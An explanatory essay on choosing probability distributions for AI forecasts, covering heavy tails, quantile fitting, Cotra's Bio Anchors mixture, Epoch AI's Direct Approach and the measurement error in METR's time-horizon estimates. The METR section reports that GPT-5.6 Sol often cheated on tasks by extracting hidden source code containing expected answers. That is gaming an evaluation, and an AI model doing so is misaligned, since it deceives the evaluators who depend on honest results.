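- Log-Laplace: the chance falls from 50% at the median to 5% at 10^30, a factor of 10 in 2 OOM. Another 2 OOM divides it by 10 again, to 0.5%.
- Log-Student-t with three degrees of freedom: the t distribution has 5% of its probability above 2.353, and 0.9% above twice that.
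- Log-Cauchy: the Cauchy distribution has 5% above 6.314, and 2.5% above twice that.

| Family | Above 10^31 | Above 10^32 | Above 10^34 | Mean, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 0.7% | 0.05% | 0.00004% | 5 × 10^29 |
| Log-logistic | 1.2% | 0.28% | 0.015% | Infinite |
| Log-Laplace | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% | Infinite |
| Log-Student-t (3) | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.3% | Infinite |
| Log-Cauchy | 3.3% | 2.5% | 1.7% | Infinite |

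The probabilities from the five families differ by a factor of 5 at 10 times the upper end of the interval, and by a factor of about 40,000 at 10,000 times the upper end. A log-uniform distribution with the same median and interval would end at 1.7 × 10^30 FLOP, so all its entries would be zero. Its mean would be 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP.

The log-Student-t and log-Cauchy always have infinite means, but the log-Laplace and log-logistic have infinite means only when the interval is wide enough. For a 90% interval of ×/÷ 100, the log-Laplace has 100^α = 10, so α is 0.5, and the log-logistic has 100^β = 19, so β is 0.64. Both means are infinite because α and β are below 1. A log-Laplace has an infinite mean once its 90% interval is ×/÷ 10 or wider, and a log-logistic once it is ×/÷ 19 or wider. Many intervals in AI forecasting are wider than that.

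If a distribution has an infinite mean, the average of simulated draws never settles. With α = 0.5, ten times as many draws typically give an average about ten times as large. Software will still print an average, and you can't tell from that number alone that the mean is infinite.

For the same interval, a heavier-tailed distribution also puts more probability near the median. The log-normal puts 59% of its probability within a factor of ten of the median, the log-Laplace 68% and the log-Cauchy 80%. A forecaster who keeps the interval but switches to a heavier-tailed family therefore becomes less confident about the extremes and more confident about the centre, and may not intend the added confidence.

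### Fitting a curve to stated quantiles

Forecasters often give three quantiles, such as 10%, 50% and 90%, and a two-parameter family usually can't match all three. Hadlock and Bickel note in the abstract of *Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distributions* that the best-fitting curve often misses the points the expert gave. Another common practice is to draw a curve through the points by hand and replace it with a few discrete values. Keelin and Powley point out in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions* (2011) that this cuts off the tails.

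Keelin's metalog, from 2016, starts from the formula for the quantiles. Khokhlov (2021), in *Conditional Value at Risk and Partial Moments for the Metalog Distributions*, sets it out. With four terms, the value that has probability p below it is

Q(p) = a₁ + a₂L + a₃(p − ½)L + a₄(p − ½), where L = ln(p / (1 − p))

The first term is the median, the second sets the spread, the third adds skew and the fourth mainly adjusts how peaked the curve is. More terms allow more complicated shapes. The formula is linear in the coefficients, so three quantiles give three linear equations for the first three coefficients. For a positive quantity, the forecaster fits the formula to ln X and converts back. The first two terms alone give the logistic distribution, so if the three quantiles are symmetrical on the log scale, the result is a log-logistic distribution, which can have an infinite mean.

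The FutureSearch forecasters' estimate of how long AI would need to learn to work without external feedback is a good test because a log-normal fitted it badly. Their quantiles were 1.7, 18.3 and 58 months. Fitting a three-term metalog to the logarithms gives a₁ = 2.91, a₂ = 0.80 and a₃ = −0.70. The upper tail is then a power law with α = 1/(a₂ + a₃/2) = 2.2, so the mean is finite. Some sets of coefficients are invalid, so a forecaster should check that Q(p) rises all the way from p = 0 to p = 1, as it does here.

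An alternative is the shifted log-logistic distribution, which *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) fits to three quantiles from experts. It also has a simple quantile formula and can skew left or right. The table compares curves that pass exactly through the three FutureSearch points.

| Curve | 99% quantile | 99.9% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal with a separate σ on each side | 149 months | 295 months |
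| Metalog fitted to logarithms | 153 months | 427 months |
| Shifted log-logistic fitted to logarithms | 105 months | 137 months |
| Shifted log-logistic fitted to months | 166 months | 432 months |

The version fitted to logarithms has a hard maximum of 172 months, which nobody stated. The version fitted directly to months gives a 7% chance of a negative time. Matching the stated quantiles is worth doing, but it does little to constrain the tail.

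In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience. Some respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, the last of them 2100, and others gave years for fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. To combine the answers, Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's points, trying metalogs first, then the Johnson family, then mixtures. For the AI researchers, the two kinds of question gave almost the same average probability by 2050, at 49% and 52%, but 76% and 90% by 2200. The year 2200 is later than every date in the first kind of question, and people who answered the second kind could not choose "never".

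Asking for more extreme quantiles helps only up to a point. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) shows that a normal curve, a t curve with five degrees of freedom and a Cauchy curve can all fit the same few judgements. If an expert gives only a median and quartiles 1 OOM either side of it, the chance of a value more than 4 OOM above the median is 0.35% under the normal curve, 1.7% under the t curve and 7.8% under the Cauchy curve. Further questions could distinguish between the curves, but according to the paper, an expert's answers are likely to become less reliable further into the tail.

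The choice of tail also depends on what an expert means by an outer limit. *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation* (2019) distinguishes an expert who thinks the value could conceivably be that far out from one who is unsure and thinks it might well be there. The density should drop quickly towards the limit for the first expert and slowly for the second. Asking the expert which they meant may be more useful than asking for a 99.9% quantile.

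### How heavy the tail should be

The main argument for heavier tails is that forecasters rarely know σ. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) uses uncertainty about the variance as a simple way to turn a thin-tailed distribution into a fatter-tailed one. The log-normal in the illustrative forecast has a log-spread of 1.22 OOM. Suppose instead that the log-spread is equally likely to be 0.54 or 1.63 OOM, which leaves the average variance unchanged. The chance of exceeding 10^30 rises only from 5.0% to 5.5%, but the chance of exceeding 10^32 rises sevenfold to 0.36%. A forecaster could easily be this unsure about σ without noticing, because the interval barely changes.

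Model error is another reason to use heavier tails. If there is a 1% chance that the whole method behind the forecast is wrong, and a 50% chance in that case that the quantity exceeds 10^32, this adds 0.5 percentage points to the probability, ten times the 0.05% that the log-normal gives. Few forecasting methods in AI deserve 99% confidence, so a stated chance of 0.05% for a value this far into the tail reflects the formula more than any knowledge.

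The first argument against power-law tails is that the quantity itself may be limited. If a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP, a training run of 10^32 FLOP costs $100 trillion, roughly a year of world economic output. A forecast of the largest run in the next few years shouldn't have a power-law tail that continues past 10^32 FLOP. This argument is strong for the compute that somebody will use but much weaker for the compute that a task requires, because a task may require more than anyone can afford.

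A forecaster may also have already allowed for model error in the interval. If they widened it from ×/÷ 10 to ×/÷ 100 because the method might be wrong, choosing a heavy-tailed family as well counts the same doubt twice. To check for this, it helps to ask what the interval would have been if the method were certainly right.

Tails can also be too heavy. The log-Cauchy gives a 0.5% probability that the illustrative value exceeds 10^48 FLOP, which is hard to justify for any quantity in this field. Because these families are symmetrical on a log scale, a heavier upper tail also means a heavier lower one. If the forecast concerns a requirement, the log-Cauchy gives a 2.5% probability that less than 10^24 FLOP is enough. Developers have already trained models with more than that, so the evidence may have ruled this out.

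For a requirement with no natural ceiling, these arguments favour a distribution with tails between those of the log-normal and the log-Cauchy, such as a log-logistic or a log-Student-t with a few degrees of freedom. If budgets limit the quantity, a log-normal with an explicit cap is easier to defend. Neither argument determines the exact shape, so the practical question is whether choosing one shape over another would change a decision.

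### Which decisions depend on the choice

The table shows some quantities a decision might use, calculated for each of the five families with the same median and interval as before. A capped mean treats every value above the cap as equal to the cap. The means are in units of 10^29 FLOP.

| Family | Chance that 10^29 FLOP is enough | Mean, capped at 10^30 | Mean, capped at 10^32 | Mean, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
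| Log-normal | 79% | 1.1 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Log-logistic | 81% | 1.1 | 7.2 | Infinite |
| Log-Laplace | 84% | 1.0 | 10 | Infinite |
| Log-Student-t (3) | 84% | 1.0 | 14 | Infinite |
| Log-Cauchy | 90% | 0.8 | 29 | Infinite |

A developer deciding whether to attempt a run of 10^29 FLOP would reach much the same view with any of the first four families. Most forecasts of dates also depend little on the choice of family. If compute grows at a steady rate, families with the same 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for compute give the same three quantiles for the date. They also give the same average date, except for the log-Cauchy, whose tails are so heavy that even the logarithm of compute has no mean.

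The choice of distribution family matters to anyone whose costs are proportional to the quantity. An insurer that covered losses distributed this way without a limit could not show that its premium was adequate, even if it charged a thousand times the median loss instead of ten. Setting a limit does more to control the risk than choosing the right distribution. The expected payout hardly depends on the family if the limit is at the upper end of the interval, but it varies by a factor of 7 if the limit is 100 times higher.

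The choice of distribution also matters for thresholds beyond current experience. Mitzenmacher gives the example of computer files. Very large files may be rare enough today for a log-normal and a power law to describe them equally well, but as memory grows and larger files become common, the two predictions can differ greatly. A forecast of how many AI models will exceed a compute threshold has the same weakness when few or no models have reached that threshold yet.

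## Mixtures and cut-offs: the compute needed for transformative AI

A log-normal has a single centre, and so do most of its rivals. A forecaster torn between several theories of how much compute transformative AI needs may have a separate estimate for each, with medians ten or more orders of magnitude (OOM) apart. A mixture combines them. It is a weighted average of distributions, one for each theory:

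p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + … + wₙpₙ(x)

Here the weight wᵢ is the probability that theory i is right, pᵢ is the distribution of the quantity if that theory is right, and the weights sum to one. To simulate a mixture, a computer picks a theory at random according to the weights and then draws a value from that theory's distribution.

### Six anchors

Cotra's forecast, usually called Bio Anchors, mixes six biological comparisons, or anchors. Each estimates the compute needed with 2020 algorithms.

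- Lifetime: a brain performing 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds (32 years) performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplies this by 1,000, partly because existing models already need far more data than a person sees.
- Neural network (three anchors): the model performs about 10^16 FLOP per second of its own experience and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters. The effective horizon is up to 17 minutes for the short anchor, up to 12 days for the medium one and up to 32 years for the long one.
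- Genome: the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8, but a horizon of 1 to 32 years.
- Evolution: animals have had neurons for about 10^16 seconds, and Cotra estimates that all the brains alive at any one time performed about 10^25 FLOP per second. The product is 10^41 FLOP.

| Anchor | Median, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
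| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Higher still | 10% |

Cotra sets the weights by judgement. She gives a probability of 80% that the compute in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, and could see someone putting it at a third. She could also see 25% on "none of these", but not 50%. Her reason is that machine learning is already far more efficient than evolution. The entire training run of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, used less compute than our ancestors' brains performed in one second. If developers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a tiny jellyfish.

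### Removing requirements that are too low

The lifetime anchor originally had a median of 10^27 FLOP, which implied a substantial chance that the largest training run of 2019 was already big enough to produce a transformative model. That run, AlphaStar, used about 10^23 FLOP and cost roughly $1 million. Cotra argues that if a few more orders of magnitude of compute were enough, some company would probably have paid for them.

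She therefore truncates every anchor's distribution gradually. She multiplies the density at a requirement of x FLOP by a factor that is 0 below 10^23, 1 above 10^27 and (log10 x − 23)/4 in between, which halves the density at 10^25 FLOP. She then rescales the result to sum to one. The lifetime anchor loses about 30% of its probability to the truncation, the short-horizon anchor about 10%, and the others less than 5%.

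An anchor that gave a high probability to values now ruled out has become less credible, so it should lose weight as well as being rescaled. By Bayes' rule, its new weight is proportional to its old weight times the share of its distribution that survives. Cotra made this correction by judgement when she set the weights, and described it as almost a factor of two against the lifetime anchor. A 30% loss of probability justifies only a factor of 1.4. Her plots don't show the loss because the software rescales every curve to the same area, which makes a truncated anchor look taller instead of weaker.

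The losses also help estimate the anchors' widths, which Cotra describes only loosely as about 5 OOM. A log-normal with a median of 10^31 FLOP loses 10% of its probability to this cut if its log-spread is about 4.5 OOM, and the remaining distribution has a log-spread of just under 4 OOM.

### Spread within anchors and between them

The variance of a mixture has two parts:

total variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

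Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of log10 compute under anchor i, and μ is the weighted average of the means. The first sum is the average spread within anchors, and the second is the spread between their means.

As an illustration, if we take Cotra's medians as the μᵢ, give every anchor a log-spread of 4 OOM, and leave out "none of these" for now, the first sum is 16 and the second is 11.9. The total is 27.9, which gives an overall log-spread of 5.3 OOM. Learning which anchor is right would remove the second sum, but would reduce the log-spread only from 5.3 to 4 OOM.

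The split between within-band and between-band variance depends partly on where the forecaster draws the boundaries. A horizon that is log-uniform over nine orders of magnitude has a variance of 6.75. Dividing that range into three equal bands, as Cotra does, leaves the distribution unchanged but puts 0.75 of the variance within bands and 6 between them.

The six anchors are rival hypotheses, so their estimates should not be averaged. If the evolution anchor is right, the lifetime anchor's lower estimate does not reduce the true requirement. The weighted average would have a log-spread of only 1.9 OOM, which would be correct only if the anchors were independent measurements of the same number.

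A single log-normal with the same mean and log-spread matches the middle of this reconstruction well, because the anchors are wide enough to overlap heavily. The log-normal puts 5% of its probability above 1.8 × 10^43 FLOP, and the six anchors together put 5.4% there. If each anchor had a log-spread of 1 OOM, the anchors would form separate peaks and no log-normal would fit them well.

The log-normal doesn't match Cotra's distribution at either end. It puts 1.4% of its probability below 10^23 FLOP, where Cotra puts none. It also leaves out the 10% she assigns to "none of these", which she represents with a dummy distribution at an arbitrary location. Adding that 10% at the top moves the median of the reconstruction to about 10^35.2 FLOP, close to the 10^35 that Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives for Bio Anchors. The 20% quantile is then 4.7 OOM below the median and the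 80% quantile 5.9 OOM above it, whereas in a log-normal the two distances would be equal.

### An upper bound, adjusted twice

The Direct Approach, which Epoch AI published in 2023, replaces biology with a scaling law. The law predicts a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, from its number of parameters N and amount of training data D:

L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

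E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. As the loss approaches E, a judge needs more text to tell the model's writing from a human expert's. Epoch AI estimates how much compute a model would need to pass as an expert for about the length of a scientific paper, since an AI that could write real science would probably be transformative. It gives this length a log-normal distribution with an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (word fragments). Another log-normal distribution, with a median of 53, describes how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal judge. Both distributions came from an internal poll.

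Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound, because developers may find a cheaper way to automate reasoning than imitating it. To turn the bound into an estimate, it moves every value towards 10^25 FLOP:

log10(new) = 25 + (5/7) × (log10(old) − 25)

The formula reduces a requirement of 10^32 FLOP to 10^30, and one of 10^39 to 10^35. This shrinks the log-spread by two-sevenths, which is hard to justify. If the true requirement is the bound divided by an unknown saving that is independent of the bound, uncertainty about the saving should widen the distribution.

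The second adjustment allows for the fact that training runs of about 10^25 FLOP, the largest in 2023, had not produced transformative AI. Epoch AI models its arrival as a random event whose rate rises with the compute C of the largest runs. If the requirement is T, the rate is (C/T)^0.3 per year, so runs of size T would take a year on average. The probability of no arrival so far is

exp(−Σ tᵢ × (Cᵢ/T)^0.3)

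where tᵢ is the number of years spent at compute Cᵢ. Epoch AI counts eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two at 10^23 and one at 10^25. The table shows the factor by which each method multiplies the density before rescaling.

| Requirement, in FLOP | Hard cut at 10^25 | Cotra's gradual cut | Direct Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 10^26 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 10^28 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
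| 10^30 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

The Direct Approach reduces the probability density even for requirements a thousand times larger than any training run so far, because its model allows for transformative AI arriving early by luck. A hard cut-off makes sense only if the requirement is a sharp threshold and developers would immediately notice crossing it.

Distributions can also lose their upper end by accident. Until January 2024, Epoch AI rescaled the probabilities of arrival dates in its charts to sum to one within this century. That removed the chance of no arrival by 2100, which was 9% in the corrected version.

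### Working the update

Matthew Barnett, who helped develop the Direct Approach, made his own estimate in 2023 that transformative AI would require about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about 3 OOM. Suppose that developers have since trained models with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that none was transformative, and that this rules out every smaller requirement. If Barnett's distribution is log-normal, the cut-off is (32 − 26.7)/3 = 1.77 standard deviations below the median. Removing the 3.9% of the probability below the cut-off and dividing the rest by 0.961 raises the median only from 10^32 to 1.4 × 10^32 FLOP.

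For a log-uniform distribution from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP, the cut-off removes the lowest 2.7 of 17 orders of magnitude, which held 16% of the probability. The median rises from 3 × 10^32 to 7 × 10^33 FLOP, a factor of 22. The same evidence has a larger effect here because the log-uniform distribution put more probability on low requirements.

This calculation is mistaken, however, because Barnett's distribution assumes 2023 algorithms, while 5 × 10^26 counts physical operations performed with later ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate that algorithms became three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to 27 times as much compute with 2023 algorithms, or 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP. The cut-off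 then removes 10% of the log-normal's probability rather than 4%, and 24% of the log-uniform's rather than 16%.

For Cotra's distribution, the base year is 2020, and six years of the same progress give a factor of 729. The run is now worth 3.6 × 10^29 FLOP. Removing everything below that from the reconstructed mixture takes out about 16% of the probability and changes the weights. The lifetime anchor falls from 5% to 2% and the short-horizon anchor from 20% to 15%, while "none of these" rises from 10% to 12%. (These changes are slightly too large, because the reconstruction keeps some low values that Cotra had already cut.)

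Cutting the distribution off completely at the converted figure is probably too strong. The efficiency gain may be smaller for the skills a transformative model needs than for the tasks on which researchers measured it. A training run for a commercial chatbot is also weak evidence of what the same compute could do with different data and training environments. A gradual cut like Cotra's, centred somewhat below the converted figure, is easier to defend.

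### Whether so wide a distribution is informative

Barnett's *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* describes Cotra's compute distribution as giving non-negligible probability to everything from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. His main complaint is that, to turn this distribution into dates, she used single numbers for the growth of hardware performance, algorithmic efficiency and spending, which left out her uncertainty about them. He also thought her hardware forecast was too optimistic. With both problems corrected, he expected the dates to be later and more uncertain, with a range hardly narrower than the "very roughly 10 to 100 years" he had believed before 2020. He still thought Cotra's report was a good answer to people who believed AI was centuries away.

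A reader replying to Barnett pointed out that extra uncertainty thickens both the early and late tails, and so should raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030. Cotra had told another reader that algorithmic progress should have a wide distribution.

Yudkowsky (2021) rejects the method itself in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a series of imagined conversations. In his view, the compute needed for AI falls as people learn more about building it, and biology can't be used to work out how much is needed at a given level of knowledge. One character defends an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose approach began the line that leads to Bio Anchors, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The character proposes that AI is unlikely to exist before supercomputers reach 10^7 operations per second and likely to exist by the time they reach 10^19. Yudkowsky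 replies that if AI did arrive within a range that wide, the match would more likely be a coincidence.

Still, he accepts that someone who can't find a narrower model should put a distribution on their uncertainty, as long as they treat it as a description of their own ignorance and don't call better-informed people overconfident for having a narrower distribution.

Cotra's answer is partly to read her anchors broadly. Any training run that uses an amount of compute typical of an anchor counts as support for that anchor, even if it looks nothing like the method she sketched. Epoch AI suggests reading her dates as a soft upper bound, since training one giant model is an unusually brute-force route and a cheaper one may arrive first. Cotra expected her forecasting model to overstate the chances of transformative AI in the near term, when obstacles such as regulation could cause delays, and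 to understate them later, when researchers would probably have found other routes. These points allow for cheaper methods, but only the 10% on "none of these" covers the possibility that brute force fails at any affordable scale.

How much a reader learns from the distribution depends on what they believed before. Someone who thought every order of magnitude from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP equally likely would put 38% between 10^30 and 10^40, where the reconstructed mixture puts 58%. That reader learns a modest amount, and a reader who had thought the requirement was far beyond 10^50 FLOP learns more.

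### What went wrong by 2026

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of a successor model with data from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Faster algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap on a log scale, since algorithms improved threefold a year rather than by the roughly 30% she had assumed. Her main source for that assumption was a study of how much less compute image classifiers needed each year to match AlexNet, a 2012 network. Later research found that progress on such an easy task can be ten times slower than at the frontier.

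This was an error in an input, and its effect is easy to separate from that of the distribution's shape. To illustrate, we assume that effective compute starts at 10^23 FLOP in 2020, about what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and grows steadily until 2030. The table gives the probability that effective compute exceeds the requirement in 2030.

| Distribution of the requirement | Growth of 3.6 times a year | Growth of 10.7 times a year |
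|---|---|---|
| Six anchors, with 10% on "none of these" | 11.5% | 37.2% |
| One log-normal, with 10% on "none of these" | 11.5% | 36.5% |
| Medium-horizon anchor alone | 6.9% | 38.2% |

Correcting the growth rate more than triples the probability, while replacing the mixture with one log-normal changes it by less than a percentage point. Using only the medium-horizon anchor makes more difference, but mainly to the small probability in the first column. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that the high and low anchors roughly cancel, so the forecast hardly changes if only the most plausible one is kept, but leaves open whether this was good design or luck.

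The retrospective also relays a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who said that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used fixed values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. Correcting this error in the distribution's shape would have improved the forecast much less than a better central estimate. If Cotra had given growth a 90% interval from 1.2 to 11 times a year, centred on 3.6 and just wide enough to include the true rate, the probability for 2030 would have risen only from 11.5% to about 15%.

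It is harder to say whether the anchors themselves were right. Astral Codex Ten considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, because METR finds that models can already do tasks that take people hours. But a model's time horizon is different from the effective horizon of its training. A model might learn to do long tasks from feedback that arrives within seconds, and Cotra gives this as one reason a short effective horizon could be enough. Progress on long tasks may therefore count in favour of the short-horizon anchor.

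## How measurement error scales with the estimate

A forecast usually starts from an imprecise measurement of today's best models. METR's 95% intervals for time horizons range from about five minutes wide for GPT-4 to more than 11,000 hours wide for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that growth is expected when errors multiply the true value. The rest arises because METR has very few tasks long enough to test the strongest models.

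### Errors that multiply

Suppose a measurement M is the true value T multiplied by a random factor:

M = T × e^ε

where ε is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. An interval for T runs from M × e^(−zσ) to M × e^(zσ). Its width in ordinary units is proportional to M, but the interval ratio, e^(2zσ), is the same for every M. With σ = 0.35 natural-log units, a 95% interval is ×/÷ 2. A measurement of 1 hour then gives an interval of half an hour to 2 hours, and a measurement of 10 hours gives 5 to 20 hours. The second interval is ten times as wide, but both have a ratio of 4.

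Other errors add a fixed amount. Someone who times tasks to the nearest minute can be wrong by up to 30 seconds, which matters for a one-minute task but not for a ten-hour one. Many measurements have both kinds of error, so the proportional model often fails for small quantities.

To check the model, a forecaster needs repeated measurements of the same items. The forecaster takes logarithms, subtracts each item's average logarithm, and plots the residuals against the item's size. The band of residuals has the same width everywhere if errors are proportional, and narrows as size increases if they are additive. Size should be the average of the repeats or an independent measurement. Plotting the errors against a single noisy measurement creates a false upward trend, because a measurement that is too high has both a large value and a positive error.

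### From task results to a time horizon

METR's method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which used 170 software and research tasks. The current suite has 228, in about 80 families of similar tasks. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. If nobody tried a task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the length instead. Each AI model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and passes or fails. The chance of success on a task of length t is modelled as

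p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the upper tail of a log-logistic distribution with median h, so each tenfold increase in length multiplies the odds of failure by 10^β. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A March 2026 METR note on its modelling assumptions gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Other figures in the note imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. β is therefore about 0.6, which means that a task ten times longer has about four times the odds of failure.

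The fit weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. The interval comes from a bootstrap, which draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the fitted horizons forms the interval.

Drawing families and tasks, not only attempts, matters because repeated attempts at a task often have the same result. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Eight attempts at one task therefore give much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

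The bootstrap shows how far the estimate might move with a different set of tasks of the same kind, but not how far it might move with other kinds of work. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

### Intervals from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

The first five rows below come from the table that METR published in January 2026 with its larger suite. In March, METR corrected an error that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which repeats a report by The Decoder. METR calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon in several ways because the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

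| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Interval ratio | Estimate ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 32–106 min | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 121 min | 74–201 min | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 min | 117–480 min | 4.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 170–729 min | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
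| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5–66 h | 13 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | At least 16 h | 8.5–55 h | 6.5 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 h | 5–40 h | 8 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 71 h | 13–11,400 h | 880 | 5.5 | 160 |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the estimate grows by a factor of 91, and the interval widens by a factor of 105, from 5 minutes to more than 9 hours. The ratio of the interval's upper bound to its lower bound is 4.3 for both models. Over that range, ×/÷ 2 therefore summarizes the error well, whereas any fixed ± number of minutes would be far too wide for GPT-4 or far too narrow for Opus 4.5.

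The ratio does dip in the middle of the range. Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes, which may be part of the reason. Tasks of those lengths can't show precisely where a model's success rate crosses 50%. Most of GPT-4's interval lies in that region, while all of o3's lies above it.

The ratio between two models' horizons is known somewhat more precisely than either horizon alone, because both models attempt the same tasks. For example, if each horizon is known to ×/÷ 2 and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the ratio is known to ×/÷ 1.9, compared with ×/÷ 2.7 if the errors were independent. Even so, METR thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

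### Where the long tasks run out

In the last four rows, the upper end of the interval is much further from the estimate than the lower end. To find an upper limit on a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it has few of them. Its January suite has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. Only 5 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert, and none takes more than 30 hours.

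Short tasks are a poor substitute for harder ones because the AI system almost always succeeds at them. In a logistic model, the information that one attempt provides about h is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so about 25 attempts at the easier task provide as much information as one attempt at the harder task.

With too few hard tasks, the horizon is an extrapolation that depends on the slope, β. Suppose the results establish that a model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks but include little data on longer ones. Its 50% horizon is then 4^(1/β) hours.

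| Slope β | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.7 hours |
| 0.6 | 10 hours |
| 0.4 | 32 hours |
| 0.2 | 1,024 hours |

If the true slope is 0.6, an estimate that is too high by 0.2 divides the horizon by 1.8, while one that is too low by 0.2 multiplies it by 3.2. The intervals for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol with cheating counted as failure are similarly asymmetric. A slope near zero gives a very long horizon, so an interval's upper end can reach 11,400 hours even when no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

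A log-normal then describes the error poorly. The logarithm of the horizon depends on 1/β, which would have a power-law tail if β could be arbitrarily close to zero. In that case the horizon itself would have a tail like that of a log-Cauchy, so the arithmetic mean of the bootstrapped horizons may not be usable.

For a moderately lopsided interval, it is enough to use a separate spread on the log scale for each side of the estimate. For Opus 4.6, the spread is 0.45 natural-log units below the estimate and 0.87 above it. A single log-normal fitted to the two ends of the interval would have a median of 18 hours instead of the estimated 12.

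METR's interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed when the task suite included more long tasks. On the old suite, which had 14 tasks of 8 hours or more, the interval was 110 to 1,268 minutes, a ratio of upper to lower bound of 11.5. With 31 such tasks, the ratio fell to 4.3. METR had also changed its evaluation software, but the new software still gave a ratio of about 12 on the old tasks, so the improvement came from the change in tasks.

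A few hard tasks also strongly affected Opus 4.6's estimate. When METR removed the 34 publicly available tasks, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons changed by 5–10%. Almost all of the fall came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks, which are machine-learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the fall only reflects how much a few tasks can change an estimate.

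For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding the cheating runs left no data on several of the informative long tasks. If those runs count as successes, METR's estimate rises above 270 hours, at least 24 times the estimate with cheating counted as failure. A bootstrap can't represent that difference, because it comes from a scoring decision, not from the sample of tasks. A forecaster could treat the scoring rules as separate hypotheses and mix the resulting distributions. METR's other evidence supports giving the highest figure a low weight, since OpenAI's benchmark results and the long-run trend suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

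METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. The much longer tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues should help bound the horizons of the strongest models, but according to Newsroom America the lengths of these tasks are estimates, and that adds another source of error.

### Noise in the human times

The bootstrap treats every task's length as exact. To measure how noisy the lengths are, METR assumed that each person's time is the true length multiplied by independent log-normal noise, with the same log-spread for every task. It then estimated that spread from tasks that more than one person completed.

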